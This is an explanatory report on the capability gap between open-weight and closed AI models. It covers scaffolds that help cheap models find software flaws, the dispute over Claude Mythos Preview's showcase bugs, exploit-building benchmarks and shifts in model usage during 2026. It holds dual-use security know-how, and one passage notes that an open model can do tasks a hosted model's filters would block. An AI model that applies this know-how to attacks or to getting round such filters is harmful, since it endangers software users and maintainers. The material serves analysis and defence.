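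*How far behind are open models?* compares the lag on separate sets of public and private tests and finds that the public ones understate it by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private tests may overstate the lag, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and a badly configured host can make a model perform worse. A bad host is unlikely to explain CAISI's result for GLM-5.2, because CAISI ran the weights on its own servers and first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check its set-up.

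Workplace tasks may be an even harder test. Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, and Mantell and Stewart report that open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis. The best closed models did better on well-defined tasks, though no closed model reliably met Epoch's standards either.

### Is the lag shrinking?

In cybersecurity, the lag shrank between 2025 and mid-2026. AISI's internal tests found a lag of six to ten months for open models released from January to September 2025, compared with four to seven months in July 2026. In December, AISI said the gap had "broadly held" since July, while the best open models had become more capable.

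The estimated lag in general ability has not shrunk steadily. Epoch put the average at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. That same month, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. Raschka's lag figures for individual releases rose from 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 to 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, then fell to 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

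Extending a trend line from a single index can mislead. In June, Dborin (*Prediction*, 2026) fitted a line to open models' lag on Artificial Analysis' main index and projected that it would reach zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin did not take the date seriously, because the average lag across 18 tests had stayed just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka found a lag of 93 days on another Artificial Analysis index.

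Scores from different versions of an index are also hard to compare, because the tests change. Artificial Analysis replaces tests between versions of its main index, and it gave Kimi K3 a score of 57 in July but the newer, better Kimi K3.1 Pro only 55 in October. Raschka used a different index for this reason. According to Willison, Kimi K3.1 Pro was ahead of Fable 5.1 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 in the October version, so it looks closer to the frontier there than in Raschka's comparison. If an index keeps the same tests for years, every good model eventually gets nearly full marks and the lag seems to vanish. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up?* therefore uses different tests for different periods.

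The length of task a model can handle has no such ceiling. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, estimates this length as the time a person would need for tasks the model completes half the time. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fitted trends to METR's data and found that closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones could. Closed models' task length doubles every 5.5 months, which puts open models about 4.4 months behind (5.5 × log₂ 1.74). Open models' task length doubles every 3.9 months, so they would catch up in about 11 months if both rates continued, though this is the same kind of extrapolation that failed in Dborin's example.

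## How scaffolding raises what an open model can do

Most estimates of how far open models lag come from tests in which nobody tried especially hard to get the best out of them. People shut out of a stronger model have good reason to try harder. They can build a better scaffold, which may let the same model complete tasks it failed on its own. The gain depends largely on whether a program can check the answers.

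### The steps of a scaffold

Suppose a security team wants to search an operating system for flaws with an open model. The code runs to millions of lines, far more than the model can read at once, so the scaffold has to decide what to give it. Fort's *System Over Model* explains that Anthropic's scaffold had Claude Mythos Preview rate each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain interesting bugs, then started with the highest-rated files. Fort is the founder of AISLE, a company that sells AI tools for finding software flaws. AISLE's free scanner, nano-analyzer, skips the ranking and sends every file to a cheap model.

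The scaffold then divides the task into pieces that the model can handle. In its first request, nano-analyzer has the model write a short briefing on a file, covering what the file does and where outside data enters it. In a second request, it supplies the briefing and asks for flaws. Longer investigations also need a way to carry over findings from earlier steps. IronCurtain, a scaffold by the security researcher Niels Provos, records them in a written journal. A coordinating agent reads the journal, but not the code, and chooses which specialised agent to run next, as Provos describes in an article published by APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region.

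Most scaffolds also give the model tools, such as text search, file editing and the ability to run programs. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang et al., 2026) measured how some scaffold components affect scores on ProgramBench, which tests whether a model can rebuild a whole program from scratch. With the open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro in a minimal scaffold that could only type commands, adding four file tools raised the score by 3.5 points, and adding helper agents designed for this task raised it by 4.5. General-purpose helper agents lowered the score. A component that shortened the model's record of its own work also lowered it, by 3.9 points, probably because it discarded details that the model needed later.

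The remaining steps are to attempt each piece several times, verify the results and combine those that pass. In nano-analyzer, the model reviews each suspected flaw several times with instructions to be sceptical, and a last request produces the final verdict. Someone still has to merge duplicates and decide what to look at first. When Fort scanned the FreeBSD operating system this way, hundreds of suspected flaws passed the reviews. Fort sorted them by confidence and examined the top 30 to 40.

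### What repeated attempts can and cannot do

A language model's answers vary from run to run, so a second attempt can succeed where the first failed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. For *p* = 0.05 and *k* = 50, that is about 92%. A model that fails 19 times out of 20 can therefore be quite dependable if something picks out the attempt that worked.

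*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown et al., 2024) popularized having a model attempt the same problem many times. In the paper, an open coding model from DeepSeek fixed 15.9% of a set of real software bugs with one attempt at each, and 56% with 250 attempts at each. Automatic tests showed which attempts had worked.

Repeated attempts don't help when a model has no chance of solving a problem, and they help very little when its chance is tiny. In *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026), a small open mathematics model made 512 attempts at each of 60 competition problems and never solved 33 of them. With a 1% chance per attempt, it would have had a more than 99% chance of solving a given problem at least once. Its chance per attempt was therefore probably well below 1% on most of those 33 problems, and a few hundred more attempts would have added little.

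Repeated attempts help less when a model tends to fail the same tasks each time. If every attempt at every task independently has a 5% chance of success, fifty attempts per task will solve about 92% of the tasks. If the model instead averages 5% because it solves one task in ten half the time and never solves the others, fifty attempts will solve only about 10%. A model that misunderstands a problem tends to misunderstand it again, so real results usually fall between these two cases.

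*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) measured how many more software flaws models find when they are run repeatedly. It ran ten cheap models, five of them open-weight, four times on each of 95 publicly documented flaws that AISLE's system had found in real software. Four passes found about 12 to 20 more flaws per model than one pass did. A statistical model that allowed for correlation between passes fitted the results much better than one that treated passes as independent.

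Switching models reduces the correlation between passes, because different models miss different flaws. Twelve passes split among three inexpensive models found 70 of the 95 flaws for $66. Four passes of GPT-5.6 luna, the best single model in the study, found 65 for $128.

### Why the verifier matters

Repetition also multiplies mistakes. If a program has 10,000 functions, 10 of them flawed, a model that catches 9 of the 10 but wrongly flags 20% of the sound functions will produce about 2,000 false alarms (0.2 × 9,990). Fewer than one in 200 of its warnings would be correct, and a team that checked them all would spend nearly all of its time on sound code.

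Running the model again and keeping every warning produces more false alarms, because each run adds another chance of error just as it adds another chance of success. With a 20% false-alarm rate per run, four runs would flag 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, of the sound functions if the false alarms were independent.

If the team then adds a check that removes 99% of the false alarms and keeps the true findings, about 20 false alarms and all 9 true findings remain. The team has about 29 warnings to read, and nearly a third of them are real, even though the model hasn't improved. But this result depends on the check keeping the true findings. If it also rejected a third of those, only six would be left.

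Some checks are much more reliable than others. Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs, has a checker that accepts a proof only if every step follows. Software tests catch the errors someone thought to test for. For flaws that corrupt a program's memory, the scaffold can run the program and check whether it crashes. Provos's workflow relies on this kind of check. Its agents may form theories by reading code, but they have to confirm them by running it. A second opinion from a language model is easier to get but less trustworthy, because it may repeat the first model's mistake.

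In *System Over Model, Tested*, the security researcher clearbluejar found that one extra check could filter out most of the flaws a scanner reported. Clearbluejar ran the scanner, nano-analyzer, on about 50 FreeBSD files with two open models that fit on a consumer graphics card. With Google's Gemma 4 31B, it reported 30 flaws, only one of which was real. The same model then traced each finding back through the code to check whether an attacker could reach it, which cut the list from 30 to 5. With OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the check cut the list from 21 to 4. In a separate trial with Gemma, the check kept a flaw already known to be real in all five runs. All the work, including failed runs, cost about $12.

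The five survivors still needed checking by hand, and clearbluejar sells a course on building such pipelines. But the code and results are public, so others can repeat the test.

### Gains outside security

The largest measured gains come from very small models. *Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) tested four scaffolds on tasks that require the model to produce a file a program can check. A Gemma model of about 2 billion parameters scored 0.82 out of 1 in the paper's own scaffold and 0.27 in the best of the other three, on the same computer with a consumer graphics card. The model usually failed in the other scaffolds because it stopped early. In 53 of 54 runs, it stopped within two minutes, although it had at least ninety.

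When the model reports that it has finished, Mingbird checks the files and rejects the report if they are missing or broken. Wang and Huang turned off most of these checks on 18 new tasks, and the average score fell by 0.15. Instructing the model to check its own work did not make up the difference. Wang and Huang designed both the scaffold and most of the tests, so an outsider might find a smaller advantage. However, Mingbird also came first or tied for first in all three parts of an independent benchmark.

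Gains for large open models are smaller. Hu and colleagues combined all their components and raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score on ProgramBench from 45.1 to 51.4, while increasing the text the model had to read by only 7%. The same model scored 52.8 with Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial scaffold. Much of the benefit came from guiding the model's exploration. On one task, a Qwen model in the minimal scaffold ran 133 experiments on the program it was meant to copy, and its version passed 25% of the tests. With the full scaffold, it ran 43 experiments and passed 68%.

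On SWE-bench Pro, a test of repairing bugs in existing software, a more elaborate scaffold barely changed DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score but cut the amount of text the model read by more than a third.

| Source | Open model | Task | Simpler or rival scaffold | Better scaffold | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Huang | Gemma 4, about 2 billion parameters | Producing files | 0.27 | 0.82 | Runs on one consumer graphics card |
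| Hu and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Rebuilding whole programs | 45.1 | 51.4 | 7% more text read |
| Hu and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Repairing bugs | 33.7 | 34.3 | 37% less text read |

Models from 2025 show gains of a similar size. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that switching scaffolds changed the open model Kimi K2 Thinking's score by up to 15% on SWE-bench Verified, an older bug-repair test. In *AgencyBench* (2026), GLM-4.6 improved by 10.6% and MiniMax-M2 by 8.6% with a scaffold from Anthropic instead of a general one, though that comparison used only ten scenarios.

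Sometimes a better scaffold mainly saves money. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models from Chinese developers, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three free scaffolds. Each model's completion rate differed by at most 8 percentage points between scaffolds, but the number of tokens per completed task differed by a factor of up to 40. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found that a scaffold built for one kind of task could sometimes match the accuracy of a general one at about a hundredth of the cost. Someone who pays for computing by the hour may value such savings more than a few extra points on a test.

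Mathematics suits this approach because programs can check many answers exactly. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes several systems from 2025 that wrote and checked proofs in a loop, or generated many proofs and selected the best. One reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad with models that were publicly available at the time. For DeepSeekMath-V2, DeepSeek trained one model to write proofs, another to check them and a third to check the second model's work. Samadi and colleagues, cited in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026), achieved gold-medal scores in the programming olympiad with open-weight models by using extra computing when running them. Some of these results also depended on special training, not just scaffolding.

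*Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026) compares two models on turning two units of a textbook into proofs checked in Lean. The open DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did it for $4.24 and the closed GPT-6.1 Sol for an estimated $26.68, but DeepSeek's model took 3 hours 50 minutes, compared with the closed model's 1 hour 32 minutes. In *A Self-Hosted, Time-Budgeted Agent for Lean Proof Refactoring*, Zhang and Shi (2026) ran a scaffold with an unmodified Qwen model on their own machine, using four data-centre GPUs, and improved 60 existing proofs within 48 hours. Neither project compared its model with and without the scaffold, but both show that a user with a modest budget and no access to the most capable models can get checked results from open models.

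### Recognising the showcase flaws

The claim that scaffolds make up for a weaker model became publicly disputed on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. AISLE used small, cheap models to try to reproduce the analysis of two flaws that Anthropic had presented as examples. One was a 17-year-old FreeBSD flaw that lets an outsider take control of a machine, and the other was the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw featured in Project Glasswing's announcement.

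The dispute mixes up three abilities: recognising a flaw when someone points to the right piece of code, finding it in a large body of code, and turning it into a working attack. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes AISLE's first test, which measured recognition. Eight models, most of them open-weight, each received the faulty FreeBSD function and some background on how the system used it, then answered once, without tools. All eight recognised the flaw, including GPT-OSS-20B, which uses only 3.6 billion parameters per token.

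The OpenBSD flaw was harder, and the instructions included a hint about the kind of arithmetic error involved. Only GPT-OSS-120B recovered the complete explanation. Kimi K2 recovered part of it, and Qwen3 32B classified the code as secure.

Two days later, Fort published a follow-up, prompted by a reader, that tested six of the models three times each on the repaired FreeBSD function. In 12 of the 18 runs, the model still reported a flaw. Only GPT-OSS-120B was right every time. The perfect score on the faulty code is therefore much less impressive, because a model that always reports a flaw would get the same score. Nearly all functions in a real program are sound, so most of these models would have given maintainers an overwhelming number of false alarms.

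Fort accepts that the models got more help in the first test than they would in a real search, but argues that a good scaffold narrows the search in the same way. That is partly right, since a scaffold can split a program into functions and show the model each one, but it doesn't start with the right hint for each function.

### Finding them in a larger body of code

Ten days after AISLE's first post, Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, tested the harder task in *Needles and haystacks* (2026). It gave five models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6 Plus) the entire file containing each flaw, without saying where the flaw was, and asked them to find it. Each model had eight tries, and none gave a completely correct answer for either flaw. On the OpenBSD file, Opus 4.6 missed the flaw in all eight tries. Qwen 3.6 Plus came closest, naming the right function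 every time but treating it as the main problem only once.

Semgrep then showed the models only the faulty function. For the FreeBSD flaw, the three American models identified the function and the nature of the bug in every run, and Qwen did so in seven of eight. Semgrep wrote in its summary that no model found the flaws "without extremely revealing hints", but these results don't support a claim that strong. Pointing to the function is a large hint, but a scaffold could supply it by working through the functions in turn.

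Eight tries is also a small sample. A model that succeeds once in twenty tries on average would fail all eight about two-thirds of the time, but it would probably succeed at least once if a scaffold made fifty attempts. Semgrep showed that a simple request is not enough, but it did not show that the models couldn't find the flaws with a proper scaffold.

The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes a test that supports this reading. Vidoc Security ran Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in OpenCode, a free coding scaffold, and spent less than $30 per file. Opus 4.6 reproduced the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, after missing it every time in Semgrep's whole-file test. GPT-5.4 missed it in every Vidoc run. Both models are closed, so the result is evidence that scaffolds help but doesn't show what open models can do.

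AISLE's second test, on 14 April, ran nano-analyzer on an entire FreeBSD file of 1,653 lines. GPT-OSS-120B found the flaw in all three runs, GPT-OSS-20B in two and Qwen3 32B in one. The reviews also removed most of the false alarms. On the repaired file, the two GPT-OSS models never reported the old flaw, and Qwen reported it once. This is good evidence that a scaffold improves an open model's judgement, because GPT-OSS-20B had been wrong about the repaired function every time in the first test.

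Fort then scanned FreeBSD's whole kernel, about 35,000 files, for unknown flaws and found several real bugs, including one that a maintainer confirmed. The scan and AISLE's other tests that weekend cost less than $100 in total. But the scan used GPT-5.4-nano, a small closed model from OpenAI. The open models examined one of the new flaws only after Fort knew which file it was in. AISLE did not report finding the OpenBSD flaw again with the scanner.

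Clearbluejar's test of open models was closer to a search. In the first run, across 50 files, both models appeared to miss the FreeBSD flaw. Gemma described a safety check that did not exist in the code, and GPT-OSS-20B flagged the flaw but reached no conclusion on whether it was real. When Clearbluejar repeated the relevant step, Gemma found the flaw in all 17 runs and GPT-OSS-20B accepted it in 11 of 14, so the first run had understated what the models could do.

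### The harness study published by APNIC

Provos himself added the faulty code behind the OpenBSD flaw in 1998. The APNIC article presents IronCurtain as proof that the ability to find such flaws comes from the scaffold as well as the model. The two main results came from different models, only one of which was open.

Provos found the OpenBSD flaw again with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which identified it by reading the code but could not test it. Claude Opus 4.6 then confirmed it by running the code, with some manual steering. Anyone could buy access to these models, but both are closed, so the result is weak evidence about open models. Provos also already knew about the flaw and pointed the scaffold at it.

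The second result is more relevant because an open model did the whole search, with no known answer to match. Provos switched the same workflow to GLM 5.1, an open-weight model from Z.ai, and directed it at a widely used software library. The model found an unreported memory flaw that had been there for 18 years and wrote a test program that confirmed it. To judge how serious the flaw was, Provos went back to a closed model, Claude Opus 4.7, and guided it by hand. The article doesn't name the library while its maintainers prepare a fix, so outsiders cannot yet check the find.

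An investigation with GLM 5.1 cost roughly as much as one with Sonnet, about $30, because it used about 27 million tokens, compared with 10 million for the Claude models. An investigation with Opus cost $150. Provos ran GLM 5.1 on Z.ai's servers. A smaller Qwen model, which might have run on a workstation, could not manage the workflow. Even with a scaffold, excluded users need a fairly strong model, and those without suitable hardware still depend on a hosted service.

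HoF-Bench is the broadest test of what cheap open models can find. DeepSeek V4 Flash rediscovered 62 of the 95 flaws over four passes, GPT-OSS-120B found 52 and GPT-OSS-20B found 40. Half of the ten models found at least 81% of the flaws in JavaScript code, but only about 31% of those in C, the language of most operating systems and much other basic software.

Those figures probably overstate the models' ability. The scanner received the files that contained each flaw, usually under a thousand lines in total, so it didn't have to search much code. Every task contained a real flaw, so the benchmark cannot measure how often the models raise false alarms about sound code. Simecek and colleagues, who all worked for or with AISLE, acknowledge that the models may have seen the public descriptions of the flaws in training.

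AISLE sells the system that surrounds the model, so it has a commercial interest in the idea that this system matters more than the model. Semgrep, which sells conventional code scanning, has a similar interest. It reports that the best results came from using conventional software to pick out suspicious code before a model looks at it. The two companies' results are still compatible. Open models can often recognise a serious flaw in a short piece of code but usually fail when simply asked to search a long file, and a scaffold recovers some of the difference.

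### Building working attacks

None of these tests shows that a scaffolded open model could match Mythos Preview at exploiting flaws. AISLE asked its models to discuss how someone might exploit the FreeBSD flaw. The models gave sensible answers, but they had no tools and built no exploits. None of them came up with Mythos Preview's way around the main obstacle, though some proposed alternatives that AISLE did not test. Fort concedes that Mythos Preview is probably unmatched at exploitation, but argues that defenders need this ability less often than they need to find and fix flaws reliably.

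Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic was most concerned about the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks, rather than its ability to find them. AISLE's tests therefore address only part of the reason for restricting the model.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) uses public evidence to assess finding flaws and building exploits separately. On tests that mostly measure exploit-building, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a margin of error of 3 to 13 months. Its advantage in finding flaws was less clear. Glasswing's partners found far more flaws than before, but they also had credits from Anthropic to spend on the search. In curl, a heavily audited program that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

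A model that can build a working exploit can prove that a suspected flaw is real, and Epoch AI thinks this partly explains why users reported few false alarms from Mythos Preview. An open model that is worse at building exploits is less able to confirm its own findings. Simpler checks, such as crashing the program on purpose, partly make up for this with memory flaws, but they help less with a faulty permission rule that lets the wrong person in without crashing anything.

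So far, new models have narrowed the gap in exploit-building much faster than any published scaffold has. Z.ai reported an ExploitBench score for GLM-5.3 that was more than double the one CAISI had measured for GLM-5.2, which was released two months earlier.

### Strong models gain from scaffolds too

If a scaffold helps a restricted model as much as an open one, people who can use only the open model get better results but stay just as far behind. Anthropic already used a scaffold when it found the flaws it showcased, so it would be unfair to compare an open model with a scaffold to Mythos Preview without one.

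Evidence is mixed on whether weaker or stronger models gain more from scaffolding. A survey, *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), found that the older GPT-4o scored between 23.2% and 38.8% on bug repair depending on the scaffold, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 stayed between 73.2% and 77.6%. Hu and colleagues also found that stronger models benefited less on bug repair, but on open-ended tasks, only the strongest models could consistently use the elaborate scaffold.

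*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five closed models in three scaffolds on questions that require web searches and file reading. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's score varied by 28 percentage points between scaffolds, more than any other model's, after Starace excluded runs affected by a software fault. GPT-5.5's score varied by only 6. Starace had predicted that the best models would depend least on scaffolds. Part of this variation may come from the tools, which differed in one scaffold. In *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), Opus 4.7's results on research tasks also varied widely between scaffolds, while the weaker MiniMax-M2.7 scored between 56% and 58% in all of them. AgencyBench's largest gain, 20.5%, also went to a closed model, Claude Opus 4.5, in Anthropic's own scaffold.

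The formula for repeated attempts suggests one reason the studies disagree. Suppose a strong model is more likely than a weak one to succeed on both an easier and a harder task, and a perfect verifier picks out any success.

| Task | Model | Chance with one attempt | Chance with 50 independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | Strong | 50% | Almost 100% |
| Easier | Weak | 5% | 92% |
| Harder | Strong | 5% | 92% |
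| Harder | Weak | 0.05% | 2.5% |

The scaffold reduces the gap from 45 points to about 8 on the easier task, but increases it from 5 points to about 90 on the harder one. Open models should therefore catch up on tasks they can already do occasionally, and fall further behind on tasks at the limit of what the best models can do. Many open models can already occasionally recognise a flaw in a short function, while building a complex exploit was probably at the limit of the best models in the spring of 2026.

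The weaker model can also be cheaper. On the easier task it needs 14 attempts to match one by the strong model, so it costs less overall if each attempt costs less than a fourteenth as much. Fort lists GPT-OSS-120B at about a six-hundredth of the price of Mythos Preview. This comparison leaves out the cost of checking the extra answers, which is small with an automatic test but large if a person has to read them all.

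*Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) found that an open model could outscore a closed one in defensive security work, where models read reports of attacks and write rules to detect them. The open GLM-5.3-flash scored 0.74 at $2 a run, while Claude Opus 5 scored 0.69 at $50. GLM-5.3-flash needed enough turns to reach that score. At the benchmark's usual limit of 70 messages, the study found no clear difference between the best open and closed models.

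Excluded users can also get help building the scaffold. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) explores having a strong model design the scaffold for a weaker one. A developer could use a public hosted model to write the scaffold and an open model to perform the tasks, including those the hosted model's filters would block.

Whether the remaining gap matters depends on what the excluded user is trying to do. A company that wants to fix its own code needs an open model good enough to find the flaws, and it loses nothing if another company's model could have found them faster. The gap does matter if the company's attackers have a stronger model, because the company has to find the flaws before they do, and the attackers can also download nano-analyzer.

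## How restrictions move users to open models

A company can build on the strongest hosted model and risk losing access, or build on a weaker open-weight model that nobody can withdraw. The export-control order of June 2026, which took Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 offline, made some users think harder about this choice. Haitham Mengad, co-founder of the AI music startup Stems Labs, told AFP that Fable 5 was "almost like a drug" and that losing it was a powerful moment to see open models as an alternative (Hürriyet Daily News, *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge*).

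### Replacing a hosted model or backing it up

Suppose a firm earns $1,000 a day with a hosted model and would earn $800 with an open one, after model costs. The hosted model has a 20% chance of being unavailable for 18 days during the year, which is how long the June order lasted. Without a backup, the firm earns nothing on those days. Keeping an open model tested and ready costs $1,000 a year, and switching to it and back costs $2,000.

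Let *H* be the daily earnings with the hosted model, *O* the daily earnings with the open model, *p* the chance of withdrawal, *L* the withdrawal's length in days, *S* the cost of switching and *K* the yearly cost of keeping the backup ready.

| Choice | Expected earnings in a year | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model only | 365*H* − *pLH* | $361,400 |
| Open model only | 365*O* | $292,000 |
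| Hosted model with an open backup | 365*H* − *p*[*L*(*H* − *O*) + *S*] − *K* | $362,880 |

The backup is worth having if *p*(*LO* − *S*) is greater than *K*. With these numbers, the chance of withdrawal must be above about 8%. The backup isn't worth having for a firm that expects only a two-day interruption, because switching would cost more than the backup could earn in that time.

Replacing the hosted model is much harder to justify, since the firm gives up $200 every day to avoid a loss on a few days. Even if the 18-day withdrawal were certain, the firm would still earn $358,400 by using the hosted model with a backup. Replacement earns more only if the hosted model's advantage falls below about $4 a day. That can easily happen when the open model is much cheaper and nearly as good, but then the firm should switch even if it sees almost no risk of withdrawal.

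The calculation assumes that a lost day costs one day's earnings. But some firms would lose customers for good or, like Legion LegalTech in June, fear for their survival. These firms should pay much more for a backup than the average loss would justify.

However, the backup can also be another hosted model. In June, Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 remained available, so most Fable 5 users could switch to another strong hosted model. An open backup mainly adds protection against a wider withdrawal or a provider that refuses a particular customer.

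### What it takes to run an open model

The memory needed for a model's weights is the number of parameters multiplied by the size of each one. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so at 4 bits (half a byte) each, its weights need 1.4 terabytes. A server with eight accelerators (specialised AI chips) of 192 gigabytes each has 1.536 terabytes of memory. The weights would take up 91% of that, leaving 136 gigabytes for the text the model is working on.

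In practice, Kimi K3's published files take up 1.56 terabytes, probably because Moonshot stores some of the numbers with more than 4 bits. That is slightly too large for that server, so the owner would need accelerators with more memory or a second server.

| Model | Parameters | Memory for weights at 4 bits | 192-gigabyte accelerators needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 8 |
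| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 800 GB | 5 |
| Amazon's Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 550 GB | 3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 700 billion | 350 GB | 2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | About 120 billion | 60 GB | 1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 15.5 GB | 1, or a consumer graphics card |

These are minimums, since every model also needs working memory. Ergo uses only 55 billion of its parameters for each token, which makes it faster and cheaper to run. It still has to hold all its parameters in memory, because different tokens use different ones.

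A small firm can therefore run a model like Gemma itself but will probably pay a hosting company to run one like Kimi K3. The host can cut off access, as the provider of a closed model can, but the firm can move to another host. OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to models from many companies, went from 78 hosting companies to 131 in a year, according to its *State of AI 2026* (2026). The firm can also store a copy of the weights and rent servers to run them only when needed.

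### Usage before and after the order

The best public evidence on demand comes from OpenRouter and a similar service, Vercel's AI Gateway. On Vercel, open-weight models grew from a ninth of all tokens in April to more than half in August. The first three rows below come from Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) and *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026), and the August figures come from Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026).

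| Month (2026) | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | Under 4% |
| June | 29% | Just under 4% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% |
| August | 56% | 14% |

In October, heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026) reported that the share of tokens had passed 70%.

The growth began before the order of 12 June. It averaged nine percentage points a month from April to June and slowed to seven in July, the first full month after the order. On OpenRouter, most of the change came before the order. Open-weight models handled 31% of tokens there in early December 2025 and 78% in late November 2026, but Tunguz had already put their share at 69.1% on 2 June. That figure covers only the models named in OpenRouter's rankings. AFP reported that the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on OpenRouter fell from 55% to 33% between January and June, and nearly all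 of that period was before the order.

Chinese models followed the same pattern. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* reports that by 22 November they had led all others on OpenRouter for 30 weeks in a row, so the lead began around the start of May. A CNBC investigation that Park describes found that Chinese models' share of tokens among US companies had been at least 30% every week since 8 February, with a peak of 46%. Later in July, Bloomberg put that share at roughly 60%, according to eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026). The order could partly explain the higher figure, but CNBC and Bloomberg may have counted differently.

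The shift also looks larger when measured in tokens than in spending. Closed models still received nearly three-quarters of spending on OpenRouter, and Anthropic alone received 64% of spending on Vercel in August. Both services attract developers who switch models easily. Ramp, which tracks its business customers' spending, found a smaller change. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) reports that 6.1% of the businesses that paid for AI in July used platforms that serve open and Chinese models, up from 4.5% in January. Anthropic and OpenAI both gained customers that month.

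### Price and new releases

The order does not appear to have driven users away from restricted models. Anthropic should have lost the most if it had, but its share of spending on Vercel dipped from 65% in May to 61% in June and was back at 65% in July. Google, which faced no such order, lost far more. Its share of tokens fell from nearly 40% in April to 11% in July, while DeepSeek's rose from under 1% to about a quarter. DeepSeek had released its V4 models in April, and the cheapest, V4 Flash, processed more tokens in July than all of Google's models combined.

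Park lists GPT-5.5 at $5.00 per million input tokens, about 36 times the $0.14 listed for V4 Flash. This difference matters most for agents, which resend their instructions, files and earlier results to the model at every step. In October, the average request from an agent on OpenRouter contained about 86,200 tokens, compared with 3,500 for a request from a person. Agents paid more per token than people did in early January, but less than a third as much by November. In *Businesses are experimenting with cheaper Chinese AI models*, Sataua (2026) also gives cost as the reason companies were trying models from Alibaba and DeepSeek.

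New releases explain most of the increase in spending on open models. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 became available on Vercel on 16 June, four days after the order, and its daily use grew about fiftyfold by the end of the month. Moonshot's Kimi K3 arrived on 16 July, and its daily use tripled within two weeks. Moonshot and Z.ai accounted for more than 90% of July's growth in open models' share of spending. Vercel calls the two models the first open ones to do a meaningful share of the work that closed models used to do.

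The timing of GLM-5.2 makes the order's effect hard to isolate. A developer who tried it in late June may have been looking for a substitute for Fable 5, or may have been curious about a strong new model at roughly a fifth of the price of Opus 4.8. Kimi K3 is easier to interpret because it came out after Fable 5 had returned. The Kimi app had more than 930,000 downloads in the week after K3's release, three times as many as the week before, according to Sensor Tower estimates in Fortune (2026). The June order probably wasn't the main reason for those downloads.

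Fable 5's own usage also suggests that users moved because of price. When the model came back on 1 July, its daily use on Vercel returned almost exactly to the earlier level. Nine in ten of the teams that used it in July were new, but it had been available for only four days in June, so a full month would bring in many new teams even if every early user came back. In August, nine in ten of the teams that had been using Fable 5 cut back. More of them moved to Claude Opus 5, another Anthropic model that costs about half as much, than to any other model.

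Large customers that switched publicly gave similar reasons, which did not depend on the June order. Thomson Reuters moved document-review work from Claude to its own model, built from Alibaba's open Qwen. Its technology chief, Joel Hron, said that specialising an open model could produce capable AI at lower cost. Harvey, a legal-technology company that used to customise closed models, trained its Tenet model on top of Kimi K3 and said that Tenet beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on complex legal tasks.

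The order may still have changed how firms prepare. Oren Michels, who runs Barndoor AI, told AFP that large companies used to commit to either Anthropic or OpenAI, but now "no one buys only one". A firm that keeps an open model as a backup sends it few requests until something goes wrong, so the usage data would miss this response, which is most often the best one by the calculation above.

### Government projects

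Governments worry about losing access for longer than a few weeks, and many are paying for AI they can run themselves. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, tracks these projects outside the United States and China in its Sovereign AI Index. The first edition, with data to January 2026, lists 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions, including 50 language models. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, a consensusdrift post by one of the index's authors, explains how the governments built them.

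| How the project built its model | Projects |
|---|---|
| On an existing open-weight model | 19 |
| From scratch | 17 |
| Both | 4 |
| Not disclosed | 10 |

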